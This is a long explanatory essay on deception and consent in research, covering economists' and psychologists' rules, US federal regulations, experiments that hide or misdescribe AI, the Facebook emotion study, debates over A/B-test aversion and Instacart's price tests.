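Many economists follow John Hey, who argued in 1998 that researchers deceive participants when they tell them something false, but not when they leave something out. Suppose that players meet "referee A" and the instructions never mention that it is a neural network. Hey's standard allows that omission, but the researchers would break the rule if they wrote "Referee A is a former player".

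Some laboratories apply this standard more strictly than others. ESSL defines deception as deliberately misinforming participants and distinguishes it from giving them incomplete information, so it would allow researchers to leave the AI unnamed. COBE Lab also counts withholding information with the intent to deceive, so its decision would depend on why the researchers didn't name the AI. The delays in the voting game are a hard case under COBE Lab's rule, because they disguised the program but had another purpose.

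The Columbia Experimental Laboratory for the Social Sciences (C.E.L.S.S.) has the strictest policy. Its *Rules* count "a violation of default assumptions" as deception and require researchers to do everything in their power to keep participants from assuming something false. Computers add up the earnings in almost every economic experiment, and nobody expects to be told. A referee that always pays equal shares is hardly different from that software. But a player who has just met three other people and then reads about two "referees" could easily assume both are people, especially when one is. The experiment that set the AI against human referees would therefore probably fail the Columbia test. It also comes close to the practice that economists in the survey rated most deceptive, although a referee is not quite a fellow player.

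CESARE's code requires its researchers to answer openly any question that does not concern the scientific purpose of the experiment. A player who asked whether referee A was a person would therefore be entitled to the truth, unless the researchers could argue that the answer would reveal that purpose.

Researchers can usually avoid deception through better design. In the bidding experiment reported in *Descriptions of artificial opponents shape human competitive behaviour* (2026), some participants read that their opponent was "human or AI", with equal chances. Of these, 104 faced a person and 118 faced a program, so the statement was true, and the researchers could compare bids against each kind of opponent without participants knowing which they faced. For *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026), by contrast, the researchers told participants that artificial agents held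 or controlled some positions when every player was human. All participants had given informed consent, but no economics laboratory described here would allow this false statement under its standard rules.

Economists in the Charness survey suggested other ways to avoid hidden computers. The most popular was the "conditional information lottery", which Nicholas Bardsley proposed in 2000. Researchers tell participants in advance that some of their tasks contain invented opponents or information and that only the real task pays, but not which task is real. This gives participants a reason to treat every task as real without being lied to. In a trial of an AI-designed rule, researchers could use this method to show players how a referee behaves in rare situations, such as a nearly empty pool, without waiting for them to arise.

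### Misleading omissions

The public-good argument applies to misleading true statements as well as lies, because participants lose trust when they discover that an experimenter fooled them by either means. Hersch therefore accuses economists of inconsistency, because an argument that justifies banning lies also justifies banning misleading omissions, and economists publish many experiments that contain them.

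In one experiment, Sheryl Ball and colleagues gave participants an economics quiz and awarded gold stars and applause on the basis of their answers. The researchers added up the numbers each person wrote down, regardless of whether the answers were correct, and in some sessions they rewarded the lowest totals. The experiment was about social status, so it worked only if participants took the stars as a sign of good answers. In another experiment, Mary Rigdon, Kevin McCabe and Vernon Smith paired cooperative players with one another and did not explain how they chose the pairs, because they feared that players who knew would pretend to be cooperative. Smith, whose early work did much to establish the ban on deception, evidently did not think it covered withholding this information.

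The same reasoning applies to the unnamed referee. A player who later learns that a program made the decisions may doubt the next experimenter who promises a human partner, even though no instruction was false. Hersch uses a broader definition of deception, taken from the philosopher James Mahon, which counts it as deceptive to deliberately let participants keep believing that all the players are human when some are simulated.

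Defenders of current practice can say that some limit is needed, and that banning lies but allowing omissions permits a good deal of useful research while preventing the worst damage. Hersch doubts that the boundary between lies and omissions is also the point where the damage becomes too great.

A more convincing reply is that participants may learn different things from lies than from omissions. Hersch acknowledges that people might discount only some of what they are told. After a surprise restart, for example, they might expect extra rounds but still believe what they read about their pay. A laboratory can also keep a promise never to state a falsehood, but it can't tell participants everything. C.E.L.S.S. requires researchers to tell participants that "whatever we tell you is indeed true", and a referee with the instructions and the data can check much of that. But participants may not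 care about the distinction. Someone who was applauded for an arbitrary total might feel just as foolish as someone who was lied to.

Economists could also accept Hersch's point and change the rule. Columbia's version bans misleading omissions as well, which rules out designs like the gold stars. The economist David Cooper has instead proposed relaxing the ban to allow deception if it does no unusual harm, the study would be prohibitively difficult without it, participants learn about it afterwards, and the results are valuable enough to justify it.

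### Online participants

Gneezy regards damaged trust as the strongest argument for the ban but doubts that economists can still prevent the damage on their own. Students who visit a university laboratory can learn that its researchers do not lie, but online workers may complete a psychologist's study in the morning and an economist's in the afternoon without noticing the difference. Most of these workers have never heard of the economists' rule, and those who have may not believe that anyone enforces it.

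Gneezy also argues that moral objections cannot explain the ban, because economists accept lies in some of their own work. To study discrimination, researchers have sent fake customers to car dealers and fake applicants to employers. These people lie about what they want and take up time that a salesperson could have spent on a real customer.

Under the proposed "split-personality" approach, physical laboratories would keep the strict rule, while online experimenters would follow a looser one that forbids outright lies but allows some misleading omissions. Gneezy would keep games about fairness and generosity in the physical laboratories because those games need the most control.

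The trials of AI-designed rules are hard to classify under this scheme. All three took place online, where the looser rule would let researchers not mention an AI referee. But the voting game was about sharing money fairly, and Gneezy wants the strict rule for that kind of experiment.

The argument about online participants also assumes that the damage levels off as more researchers deceive people. In the invented example, each new deceiver takes 3 points from every laboratory however many others already deceive, so psychologists' use of deception would not excuse an economist who did the same. If online workers already distrust every instruction, one more misleading study does little harm, and Gneezy is right that restraint achieves little. If they still believe most of what they read, another misleading study can still reduce their trust.

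Gneezy also mentions van de Ven's idea of an online laboratory with strict rules that every participant knows about. It would suit trials of AI-designed rules, which need far more people than a university laboratory can seat. ESSL's laboratory holds 40 people, and the main voting experiments had enough players to fill it more than 119 times.

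## The psychologists' view: deception is allowed under conditions

Psychologists judge deception study by study instead of banning it. Under their conditions, researchers could tell players that referee A was a person when it was a neural network, if they could show why the lie was necessary for the study.

### Behavior that disappears under observation

The main argument for deception is that people stop behaving normally once they know what a researcher is looking for. The usual example is conformity. As Hertwig and Ortmann explain in *Deception in Experiments*, people are less likely to give in to a group if they know the experiment measures how easily they do so. People also hide their prejudices when they think a researcher is looking for prejudice, so fully disclosing an experiment's purpose might leave the researcher with nothing to study.

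Researchers also deceive people to study situations that are too rare to wait for. In a 1968 experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané, students in separate rooms talked over an intercom and heard a recording that sounded like another student having a seizure. Of the students who thought nobody else could hear, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. A questionnaire probably wouldn't have revealed this, because few people expect to ignore someone in danger.

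A lie can spare people harm. Suppose researchers want to know whether residents would protest if the charging program wrongly sent a neighbor to the back of the queue for a week. They could do this to a real neighbor, but inventing one is kinder. *On the (Mis)Use of Deception in Web-Based Research*, which opposes deception, mentions this as one of the arguments used to defend it.

However, the argument from conformity justifies less deception than it seems to. Researchers can often observe unguarded behavior just by hiding a study's purpose, and Hertwig and Ortmann report wide agreement that withholding a hypothesis is not deception. Researchers who want to know whether residents leave fully charged cars on the chargers more often when a program runs the queue can leave that question unmentioned. They need to lie only when participants must believe in something that does not exist.

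The conditional information lottery, which warns people that some of their tasks are invented, might work for a sudden failure of the queue. It would not work for the seizure, because a student who suspected the seizure was invented might not get up to help.

### Milgram and Baumrind

The modern dispute began with Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, published in 1963. Milgram told 40 men that they were helping with research on memory. An experimenter instructed each man to give another participant stronger and stronger electric shocks for wrong answers. The other participant was an accomplice and the shocks were fake. Twenty-six of the men continued to the last switch, marked 450 volts. Many of them sweated, trembled or begged to stop.

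The psychologist Diana Baumrind objected in 1964 that Milgram had caused people distress that might do lasting damage to their self-respect and trust in authority. She doubted that talking to them afterwards could undo this. She also thought a laboratory was a poor place to study obedience, because volunteers arrive expecting to do what the experimenter asks.

Milgram replied that he had not foreseen such tension, that the men had met their unharmed "victim" before leaving, and that 84% of those who answered a later questionnaire were glad to have taken part. About 1% were sorry. But people who regret something they did have a reason to decide that it was worthwhile, and being glad afterwards is not the same as having agreed beforehand. The tension could also have surprised Milgram only at first, since he ran many more versions of the experiment after seeing how the first participants reacted.

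Herbert Kelman, a social psychologist who wrote about deception in research in 1967, thought that many important questions could not be studied without it, but that each deceptive study would make future participants more distrustful.

### The conditions in the APA's code

The American Psychological Association (APA) lists its conditions for deception in standard 8.07 of its ethics code and covers debriefing in standard 8.08. Suppose researchers want to know whether residents tolerate longer waits when they think their neighbors designed the charging queue. They put up a notice saying that a residents' committee designed it, although an AI did and the committee never met.

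The study must have significant scientific, educational or applied value. This study might qualify, because any landlord who introduces a new rule could use the answer. An association that invented the committee only to head off complaints would not meet the requirement. The code leaves this judgment to the psychologists who want to do the study, and most of them probably consider their own work important.

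Researchers must also have determined that no effective honest method is feasible. The invented committee does not meet this condition, because the association could ask volunteers in some buildings to choose between two queues produced by the program. This would take a few evenings and make the notice true. Researchers often neglect this condition. *On the (Mis)Use of Deception* draws on a collection of 770 studies of prosocial behavior, such as sharing and cooperation. Of these, 266 gave participants false information, many of them even though an honest alternative was available.

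Psychologists may not deceive people about research that is reasonably expected to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. A longer wait for a charger will rarely cause either, but a trial of a rule for allocating emergency housing easily could, and the code would then forbid deception however valuable the results.

The researchers must explain the deception as early as feasible, preferably when a person's participation ends and at the latest when data collection ends. If some buildings finish the charging trial in May and others in July, the researchers could argue for waiting until July, because residents of different buildings talk to each other. Residents who finished in May would then believe in the committee for two more months.

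Finally, participants may withdraw their data once they know the truth. This works well for a questionnaire but badly for a rule that applies to a group. If Ann withdraws her data from the voting game, the researchers lose the contributions they need to explain what the referee paid Ben, Cal and Dee, and would probably have to discard the whole game. If one player in twenty withdrew, independently of the others, about 19% of groups of four would lose at least one member. A team that expected this could recruit extra groups, but it might also be tempted to make withdrawal inconvenient.

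Standard 8.08 requires psychologists to promptly offer participants information about the study's nature, results and conclusions, and to take reasonable steps to correct any misconceptions they know participants have. Psychologists may delay or withhold this information for scientific or humane reasons if they reduce the risk of harm. This permission is hard to reconcile with the deadline in standard 8.07 for disclosing deception. The most natural reading is that researchers may postpone telling participants the results, but not that they deceived them.

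Online researchers often fail to meet these standards. *On the (Mis)Use of Deception* examined 42 published online studies that had deceived participants. Only 14 reported any debriefing, and none reported a way to reach people who left early. When the paper's researchers contacted the teams that ran these studies, 56% replied, and all confirmed that people who dropped out had not learned the truth.

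A "leave the study" button reaches only the participants who click it. Researchers can reach people more reliably by collecting email addresses separately from the data and sending everyone an explanation and a code for withdrawing. If a recruitment site forbids collecting addresses, researchers can usually send the message through the site. Either method would suit a trial of an AI-designed rule, because players who leave a group game early may be the ones who disliked the rule most.

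The APA is revising its code but had not adopted a new version by August 2026, when its convention program, *Ethics Committee Presents*, still listed a session on the "current draft". The conditions above therefore continued to apply. The public draft of December 2024, APA's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2024), keeps most of them but no longer requires the study's value to be "significant". Read literally, it would allow deception in a trivial study that had no non-deceptive alternative. It would also require psychologists to report results to both participants and their communities, which makes sense when the rule being tested affects a whole building. The drafting group received more than 2,650 comments, and the wording may well change.

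### The US federal rules

Ethics committees in the United States apply a separate set of conditions to research that the Common Rule covers, which is mainly research with federal support. Under section 116(f) of HHS's *Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), a committee can waive or alter informed consent only if it finds and documents that:

1. The research involves no more than minimal risk, meaning no more harm or discomfort than people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine examinations.
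2. Researchers could not practicably carry it out without the waiver or alteration.
3. If they use identifiable information, they could not practicably do the research with anonymous data.
4. The waiver or alteration will not adversely affect participants' rights and welfare.
5. Participants will receive additional relevant information afterwards, whenever that is appropriate.

These criteria do not mention deception, but they largely overlap with the APA's. The main difference is that this part of the federal text includes no test of the study's value. It requires instead that the study not be practicable without the waiver, and a committee could read "not practicable" as anything from impossible to expensive.

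An alteration keeps consent but lets researchers omit or change some items, such as the explanation of the study's purpose. This makes it the obvious choice for a study that recruits volunteers and misleads them. But a committee that grants an alteration must still meet the general requirement to give volunteers the information that "a reasonable person would want to have" before deciding. If a reasonable person would want to know that a program will decide their pay, the committee cannot approve a consent form that hides it. Oddly, the committee could still waive consent entirely under the same five criteria.

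Trials of public programs can avoid some of these criteria. Under section 116(e), a committee may waive consent for research on public benefits or services if state or local officials conduct or approve the research and it could not practicably be done without the waiver, even when the risk is more than minimal. A federal agency's own trials of benefit programs are exempt from the Common Rule if the agency publicly lists each one before it starts. A state testing an AI-designed formula for housing benefits could therefore face fewer conditions than a university testing a game about flowers, even though the benefit claimants would have far more to lose than the players.

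Another exemption, in Section 104(d)(3), covers "benign behavioral interventions" with adults who agree in advance. These must be brief, harmless and painless, with no significant lasting effects and no reason to expect offense or embarrassment. Researchers must also protect participants' privacy, for example by not recording their identities. HHS's examples include playing an online game and dividing a small sum of money, which together come close to describing the voting game.

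Such a study can deceive people about its nature or purposes and remain exempt only if they authorize the deception beforehand. A study without that authorization is not exempt, but it is not forbidden either.

HHS (2017) published an advisory committee's recommendations on how to read the exemption, though they are not law. In one example, restaurant customers agree to complete a survey after their meal, knowing that researchers will reveal some details of the study only at the end. The researchers then vary whether the bill suggests a tip. The study qualifies because the customers agreed to the secrecy and both kinds of bill are common. In another example, students use a simulated dating app, and a member of the research team posing as a possible date rejects them. Although the students knew that the researchers were hiding something, this study does not qualify, because many students would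 feel ashamed or humiliated.

The committee took "brief" to mean a few minutes to a few hours on a single day. It excluded a study that played music in nursing home rooms every night for two weeks, though it considered the music benign. The three-month charging trial would not qualify for the same reason, and because some residents would not have agreed to it. The exemption therefore suits laboratory and online games, but hardly any trial of a rule that people live under.

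### A notice for authorized deception

Researchers who wanted to hide the AI in the voting game could show players this notice before they agree to take part:

> Some of what we tell you about the purpose of this study, or about who or what divides the coins, may be incomplete or untrue. Everything we tell you about your pay, the risks and your right to leave is true. Before you go, we will explain what we hid or misstated and ask whether we may keep your data.

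The notice lists the topics players may be deceived about because the federal exemption mentions only a study's "nature or purposes". A player who agreed to some secrecy about the purpose might not expect a lie about the referee. The promise about pay addresses the economists' main worry, since players can doubt what they read about the referee and still believe that their votes and coins count.

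The warning's phrase "who or what" could make some players suspect a machine. If everyone reads the same notice, that suspicion should be about equal in all groups, so comparisons between groups remain fair. It could still change how players behave in general. A vaguer notice would arouse less suspicion, but players would understand less clearly what they were authorizing.

### Invented AI in experiments

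Researchers in human-computer interaction often deceive participants about the AI itself. *The AI that wasn't* (Collins, 2025) describes two versions of this. In one, no AI exists and the researchers write the supposed AI's answers. In the other, the AI is real but the researchers misdescribe it.

*To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, describes an experiment with an invented AI. Participants saw a picture of a meal and chose an ingredient to replace to reduce the carbohydrates but keep the flavor. A simulated AI made suggestions and correctly identified the ingredient with the most carbohydrate 75% of the time. The researchers simulated the AI instead of training a model because they "wanted to have control over the type and prevalence of error". They found that people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the design made them stop and think, for example by asking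 for their own answer first.

Rastogi and colleagues (2022) used a real model but overstated its accuracy. They were studying anchoring, the tendency to stay close to an initial suggestion, and wanted participants to start out trusting the AI. They told participants that the model was 85% accurate and chose practice examples on which that was true. Its accuracy was actually 70.8% on the full training set and 66.5% on the test data.

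Participants could hardly have discovered this during practice. According to Collins, they saw 15 examples, so the closest the model could come to 85% was 13 correct answers. A model that is 70.8% accurate would get at least 13 right about 14% of the time, even if the examples were chosen at random.

The researchers defended the false figure as realistic, because a model can perform worse on new cases than on those it learned from. That is a good reason to study misplaced trust, but it does not show that the researchers needed to lie. They could have written that the AI was right in about 85% of the practice examples, which would have been true, though still misleading because they had picked the examples. This might have inspired less trust than the false statement, but a small pilot study could have checked.

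The case for inventing an AI's answers has also weakened since 2021. Training a program to recognize the ingredients of a meal was a project in itself then, but general-purpose chatbots can now do it from a photograph. Researchers who want a 75% success rate can collect real answers and show three correct ones for every wrong one. They can then truthfully say that an AI produced each answer, withholding only how they selected the answers. Collins praises Lai and colleagues (2022), who had already done the extra work of building a real system to identify hate speech and showed participants the words behind its decisions.

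An experiment with invented answers can still show how people respond to advice. Because Buçinca's team controlled the AI's mistakes, they could attribute differences between groups to the screen design. The same method could show whether residents notice when a charging program makes an obvious mistake, or whether an appeal button makes them more likely to challenge it.

A simulated AI cannot show how a real system would perform, because the researchers decide how often it fails and in what way. A real program might repeatedly make the same mistake with one kind of meal, and regular users might learn to watch for it. Participants also have to believe the AI is real, because those who see through the story are reacting to a researcher's puzzle instead. Collins suspects that in many experiments of the past decade, participants did not believe it.

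These limits matter more for a rule that governs a group, because its decisions depend on what people do. In the flower game, the researchers discovered the AI manager's pattern of exclusions and generous offers by training the network. If they had written a rule by hand and called it an AI, the players' earnings would have reflected the effects of the handwritten rule, and the ratings would have shown how people react to such a rule when they think it comes from an AI.

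A team that wants to test an AI-designed rule already has the rule, so it seldom needs to invent one. Simulation is easiest to justify when a fault is rare or dangerous, such as a program suddenly no longer giving slots to disabled drivers. Researchers could reasonably show volunteers an invented fault like this in a laboratory, with a notice like the one above, instead of causing a real one in twenty buildings.

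## The platforms' view: routine experiments need no separate consent

Online platforms mostly experiment on people who have agreed to use a product but not to take part in a study. Defenders of these experiments say no further consent is needed, because companies already change their products for everyone without asking, and testing a change at least shows whether it was a good idea.

### The Facebook experiment

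The dispute became public in June 2014, when Adam Kramer of Facebook and two academics, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, published the January 2012 emotion experiment. The journal, PNAS, soon attached an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* by its editor-in-chief, Inder Verma.

Facebook randomly selected 689,003 people who used the site in English. From January 11 to 18, it changed their News Feed, the page that shows a selection of friends' posts. Facebook sometimes left out posts with positive words for some users and posts with negative words for others. Each such post had a 10% to 90% chance, depending on the user, of being left out when that person opened the feed. It might appear the next time, and users could still see it on the friend's own page. The experiment did not affect private messages.

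Software sorted the posts by counting words, so no researcher read them. A post counted as positive if it contained at least one positive word, so "not happy" would probably have counted as positive. This method classified 46.8% of posts as positive and 22.4% as negative. Two comparison groups lost a similar number of posts chosen at random. The right comparison for a user who lost 10% of positive posts, for example, was someone who lost 4.68% of all posts.

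About 155,000 people in each of the four groups wrote something that week. When Facebook hid positive posts, the share of positive words in users' own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points and the share of negative words rose by 0.04. When it hid negative posts, negative words fell by 0.07 points and positive words rose by 0.06. The average participant wrote about 200 words, so the largest effect amounts to one fewer positive word for every five people. Hiding positive posts also made people write 3.3% less, which probably matters more to a company that depends on its users' posts.

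Kramer and colleagues wrote that the experiment was consistent with Facebook's Data Use Policy, which all users accept when they open an account, "constituting informed consent for this research". Kramer's co-authors, Hancock and Guillory, were a professor and his graduate student at Cornell University at the time of the experiment. Cornell's ethics committee decided that its rules did not apply, because Facebook had conducted the experiment for internal purposes. But the paper credits all three researchers with designing the study, so the committee's decision depended on who carried out the experiment rather than who designed it.

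PNAS requires its authors to follow the Common Rule. Verma explained that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow it when collecting the data, and stood by the decision to publish. But Verma also called it "a matter of concern" that Facebook might not have fully respected the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out.

### Terms of use are not informed consent

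The law professor James Grimmelmann answered the paper's claim about consent in 2014, and at greater length the following year in *The Law and Ethics of Experiments on Social Media Users*. People who click "I agree" enter into a contract, and courts will often enforce it even if nobody read it, since online business would otherwise be very difficult. Informed consent has a different purpose. Participants must learn that they are in a particular study, what will happen to them, what the risks are, and that they may refuse or stop without losing anything. Facebook's users learned none of this. In January 2012, the policy they had accepted did not even mention research, and Facebook added the word only that May, as the journalist Kashmir Hill reported in Forbes.

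Grimmelmann is right about this. A resident who signed a lease with a clause about "improving our services" has not agreed to three months of AI-ranked charging slots, and a longer clause would not help much if residents must sign it to get a flat. However, this shows only that Facebook did not have informed consent, and the stronger defence of platform experiments is that it did not need it.

### The case for testing without asking

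The psychologist Tal Yarkoni argued in *In defense of Facebook* that critics had misunderstood both the experiment and the site. Facebook has always chosen which posts people see, so there is no natural feed for an experiment to disturb. The company hid some emotional posts but added none. The largest effect was two hundredths of a standard deviation, comparable to making American men a twentieth of an inch taller. People who write gloomier posts do not necessarily feel gloomier, since they may just think it tactless to boast when their friends have bad news.

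Hiding cheerful posts and adding sad ones both make a feed less cheerful, so it matters little which of them Facebook did. The small effect is reassuring, but nobody knew its size before the experiment. A commenter on Yarkoni's post made that objection and asked what the change might do to someone contemplating suicide. Someone pointed out in reply that US rules compare a study's risks with those of ordinary life, and that ordinary feeds already include news of deaths and illness.

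That reply is reasonable for most users, but it doesn't explain why Facebook had to begin with 689,003 people. By the usual formula for sample sizes, a pilot with about 400 people per group would have had an 80% chance of detecting an effect ten times as large as the one Facebook found. The pilot could have ruled out serious harm to the average user before the company went further, though neither it nor the averages in the full experiment could have ruled out harm to a few vulnerable people.

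Michelle Meyer, a bioethicist and legal scholar, argued more generally that it is sometimes more ethical to run an A/B test without consent than to follow one's intuition and impose A on everyone (summarized on the website of Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center, 2015). People who object only to the test suffer from what Meyer calls the "A/B illusion", because they see risk, uncertainty and unequal power in the experiment but overlook them in the untested policy.

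The argument can be set out in these steps:

1. The company may give either version to everyone without asking.
2. Both versions are acceptable, and nobody knows which is better.
3. A user in the test gets one of these versions, and so faces nothing worse than the company could have imposed anyway.
4. The test shows which version is better, and the company then uses it.
5. The test is therefore at least as acceptable as choosing a version by guesswork.

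Pearson, an education company, tested encouraging messages in its mathematics and computer science software by giving different schools different messages or none. Critics condemned the test. But students who saw no messages attempted more problems, so a company that had trusted its instincts and added the messages without testing them would have given everyone the worse version.

### Testing the premises

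A company's legal right to change a product does not prove that people should have no say in the change. If a landlord doesn't ask for consent before imposing a new charging queue or before testing one, it may be that it should ask in both cases. Meyer and her co-authors accept in their later work that it is often perfectly reasonable to insist on consent before anyone imposes an untested policy.

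People can also respond more easily to a change made for everyone than to a hidden test. When every household gets the new queue, residents notice, compare experiences and complain to the same office. If only half the buildings have it and nobody has announced a test, a resident with a long wait may blame bad luck.

The first premise clearly fails when one version contains a lie. In *Please, Corporations, Experiment on Us*, Meyer and Chabris mention that the dating site OkCupid told some users they were good matches when its own software rated them as poor ones. They consider the outrage over both OkCupid and Facebook misguided. But OkCupid could not have defended telling all its users that bad matches were good, so it cannot defend the test by saying it could have done so. In the terms used here, OkCupid actively deceived users, while Facebook withheld information.

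The second premise is the hardest to satisfy when an AI chose one of the versions. The housing association knows what first come, first served is like, because residents have lived with it for years. It knows the aim of the program's formula, but not which households will lose out. It could recalculate two years of bookings under the formula and see which households' waits would have grown the most. This would miss any change in how people behave, but it might show, for example, that residents on night shifts would hardly ever get a slot.

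The board should then ask whether it would impose this formula on all 300 households. If it would hesitate, Meyer's argument does not justify imposing the formula on 150. A trial with a way to stop it and slots reserved for the people most at risk might still be justified as a cautious first step, but that is a different argument, and it makes the residents' agreement more important.

Some programs also keep changing their rule during the trial. A ranking or pricing system may try hundreds of versions in a week without anyone having judged each one acceptable. The company can approve only the limits, such as a maximum wait of one night or a maximum price increase of 3%. The premise then has to hold for the worst version the limits allow, since somebody may get it.

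The third premise is strongest for changes that affect each user separately, such as the color of a button. It is weaker for a shared resource such as the chargers, because people under one version can affect people under the other. A test can also create an inequality that neither version would create if everyone had it. Residents might accept a charge of £4 or £5 per night if everyone paid the same, but object to paying £5 while the family next door pays £4.

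Finally, the company has to use what it learns for the benefit of the people it tests. Yarkoni admits that most platform experiments are meant to raise revenue, but argues that they often improve the product as well. This is plausible for search results, where users and the company both want good answers, but much less so for prices. Yarkoni also predicted that the backlash would stop companies from publishing their experiments but not from running them. That is a good reason to value openness, but a company can publish its experiments and still tell its users about them.

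### Do people object to tests or to policies?

Meyer's "illusion" is partly a claim about psychology, which researchers have tested. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 people, mostly online workers and users of mobile devices, along with some healthcare staff. Each participant read about one decision and rated it from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). In the first study, a hospital director wanted to prevent infections. Some participants read that all doctors would have safety rules printed on their badges, others that a poster would hang in every treatment room, and others that the director would assign patients at random to one or the other. The average ratings were 3.93 for the badges, 4.35 for the posters and 2.74 for the experiment.

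Another study used seven situations outside the hospital. The last column adds the two preceding percentages for comparison with the objections to the test.

| Situation | Objected to the test | Objected to A | Objected to B | A and B added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic testing | 21.2% | 15.5% | 8.8% | 24.3% |
| Self-driving cars | 28.0% | 11.5% | 19.0% | 30.5% |
| Retirement plans | 36.8% | 19.4% | 19.4% | 38.8% |
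| Recruiting health workers | 16.7% | 9.4% | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| Reducing poverty | 35.0% | 24.0% | 10.7% | 34.7% |
| Teachers' well-being | 31.7% | 12.1% | 27.8% | 39.9% |
| Basic income | 21.9% | 20.6% | 18.9% | 39.5% |

In every situation more people objected to the test than to either policy, although for basic income the difference was too small to be reliable. Meyer and colleagues also read the reasons people gave in four of their experiments. None of the descriptions mentioned consent, but 18% of those who had read about a test complained that nobody had asked or notified the people affected, compared with fewer than 1% of those who had read about a policy. Of those who had read about a test, 24% complained about experimenting on people as such, for example by calling them "guinea pigs".

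Robert Mislavsky, Berkeley Dietvorst and Uri Simonsohn reached the opposite conclusion in *Critical Condition* (2019). In six studies, people judged either a company's policy changes or experiments that tested them. In one preregistered study (Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn, 2018), the researchers asked, "Is it okay for Amazon to do this?" When people found every policy in an experiment acceptable, they also accepted the experiment, even if it involved deception, unequal outcomes and no consent. When they found one policy unacceptable, they rejected the experiment too, but less strongly than the policy itself.

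The same three researchers explained the disagreement in a blog post, *Experimentation Aversion* (Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn, 2019). Suppose a restaurant randomly serves each guest a dessert with either milk or peanuts. If 30% of guests cannot eat milk and another 30% cannot eat peanuts, serving everyone the same dessert would upset 30%, but the lottery would upset 60%, even though none of these guests dislikes lotteries. The percentages in the table fit this explanation, because objections to the test never clearly exceed the sum of objections to the two policies.

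That sum is an upper limit, since some people would object to both policies. Each participant in Meyer's studies rated only one decision, so Dietvorst and colleagues had to estimate the overlap. They asked 99 new people to rate both policies in each of the seven situations and found a correlation of 0.33. They used that correlation to pair ratings from the original data, then took the lower rating in each pair. This "worst policy" rating averaged 3.44, compared with 3.48 for the experiments, so the apparent aversion disappeared.

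They did not reanalyze the medical scenarios but criticized how Meyer's team had described them. A director who tests badges against posters evidently knows about both and withholds one from some patients for no stated reason, whereas a director who only puts up posters may never have thought of badges.

Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) answered the statistical objection in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments* by having 1,955 people rate both policies and the test. In four of five situations, all except self-driving cars, participants rated the test lower on average than the policy they liked least. Overall, 24% objected to the test without objecting to either policy, which the dessert example cannot explain. But opinions were divided, with 44% ranking the test as the worst of the three options and 37% ranking it as the best.

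Nina Mazar, Christian Elbæk and Panagiotis Mitkidis tried to repeat these results in 2023. They succeeded with the original scenario but not with six modified versions, and concluded that the aversion is neither general nor robust. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, replied that the six versions had changed too many things at once, including the number of questions and the length of the descriptions. Nobody can tell which change mattered, and participants may have stopped paying attention.

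Some people probably do object to tests of policies they would accept, but their number seems to depend heavily on the situation and the wording. Their objection may be less irrational than Meyer suggests. Most people have heard that medical experiments require consent, so the word "experiment" could remind them of that rule, while "the director decides" would not. Almost all of these participants judged invented decisions that affected other people. Customers who discover that they have been in a test themselves may react differently, as Instacart's customers did.

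### Price tests on Instacart shoppers

Instacart is a US company that delivers groceries from other companies' stores. On December 9, 2025, the think tank Groundwork Collaborative, the consumer organization Consumer Reports and the media organization More Perfect Union published an investigation of its prices. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) describes how volunteers on a video call chose the same store on Instacart and put the same 18 to 20 products in their carts at the same time. They took screenshots of the prices but bought nothing. A smaller group did the same in a conference room in Washington, D.C.

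The investigators ran five such tests in September 2025, at two Target and three Safeway stores. They received prices from 437 people and analyzed 193 submissions after removing incomplete or incorrect ones. They found more than one price for 74% of the products. For those products, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. One Safeway in Washington offered a dozen eggs at five prices from $3.99 to $4.79. A basket in Seattle cost between $114.34 and $123.93. Across the five stores, basket totals differed by about 7% on average.

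The investigators calculated that this could make a difference of about $1,200 a year for a family of four. That figure compares a family that always gets the highest total with one that always gets the lowest, and assumes both buy all their groceries through Instacart. If the company assigned prices at random and changed the groups from time to time, most families would have lost much less, and some would have saved money.

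Instacart said that its tests were random, short and limited to ten retail partners, and that most customers saw the standard price. It denied using personal or demographic data in them. Consistent with this, the investigators found no meaningful link between the prices and shoppers' age, race, gender, income or use of Instacart, but with only 193 people across five stores, they could have missed a small link. Instacart acknowledged that food brands may use data about shoppers' behavior to decide on discounts.

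Unlike Facebook, Instacart had openly told retailers, though not shoppers, that it didn't disclose its experiments to shoppers. It wrote on its website that "End shoppers are not aware that they're in an experiment" and called the price changes negligible.

Everyone at a Washington Safeway saw ketchup on sale for $4.99, but the crossed-out "original" price was $5.29 for some shoppers and $5.34, $5.39 or $5.59 for others. Unless the store had charged all of these prices before, some shoppers saw a false discount, which would be active deception rather than just withholding information.

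### How far AI set the prices

Instacart bought Eversight, which makes AI pricing software, in 2022. In 2023 Instacart began offering retailers price tests on individual products, Shannon Carroll reported in Quartz. Groundwork Collaborative quotes Instacart's claim that the software can raise a store's sales by 1% to 3% and the extra profit on each additional sale by 2% to 5%. Instacart's chief executive told investors in 2024 that AI-powered algorithms helped the company find out which kinds of products customers were most price-sensitive about.

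This shows that AI software ran the tests or helped to analyze them, but not that an AI chose the prices. The investigators saw only what appeared on shoppers' screens, so they could not tell whether a program or a pricing manager had decided on $4.79 for eggs. Instacart says that retailers set and control their own prices. That was not true of Target, which told the investigators that it had no business relationship with Instacart. Instacart then admitted that it copied Target's public prices and added its own charge, and that it had been testing how large the charge should be.

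The role of AI is therefore uncertain, but the case is still a useful test of the platforms' defence. The first premise holds because a store may lawfully charge every customer $4.79 for eggs. The second fails because shoppers already know that the cheaper eggs are better for them. According to the Associated Press' *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025), the tests were meant to help retailers learn how much more people would pay. Shoppers also cannot compare stores properly when the price on their screen may differ from the price others see.

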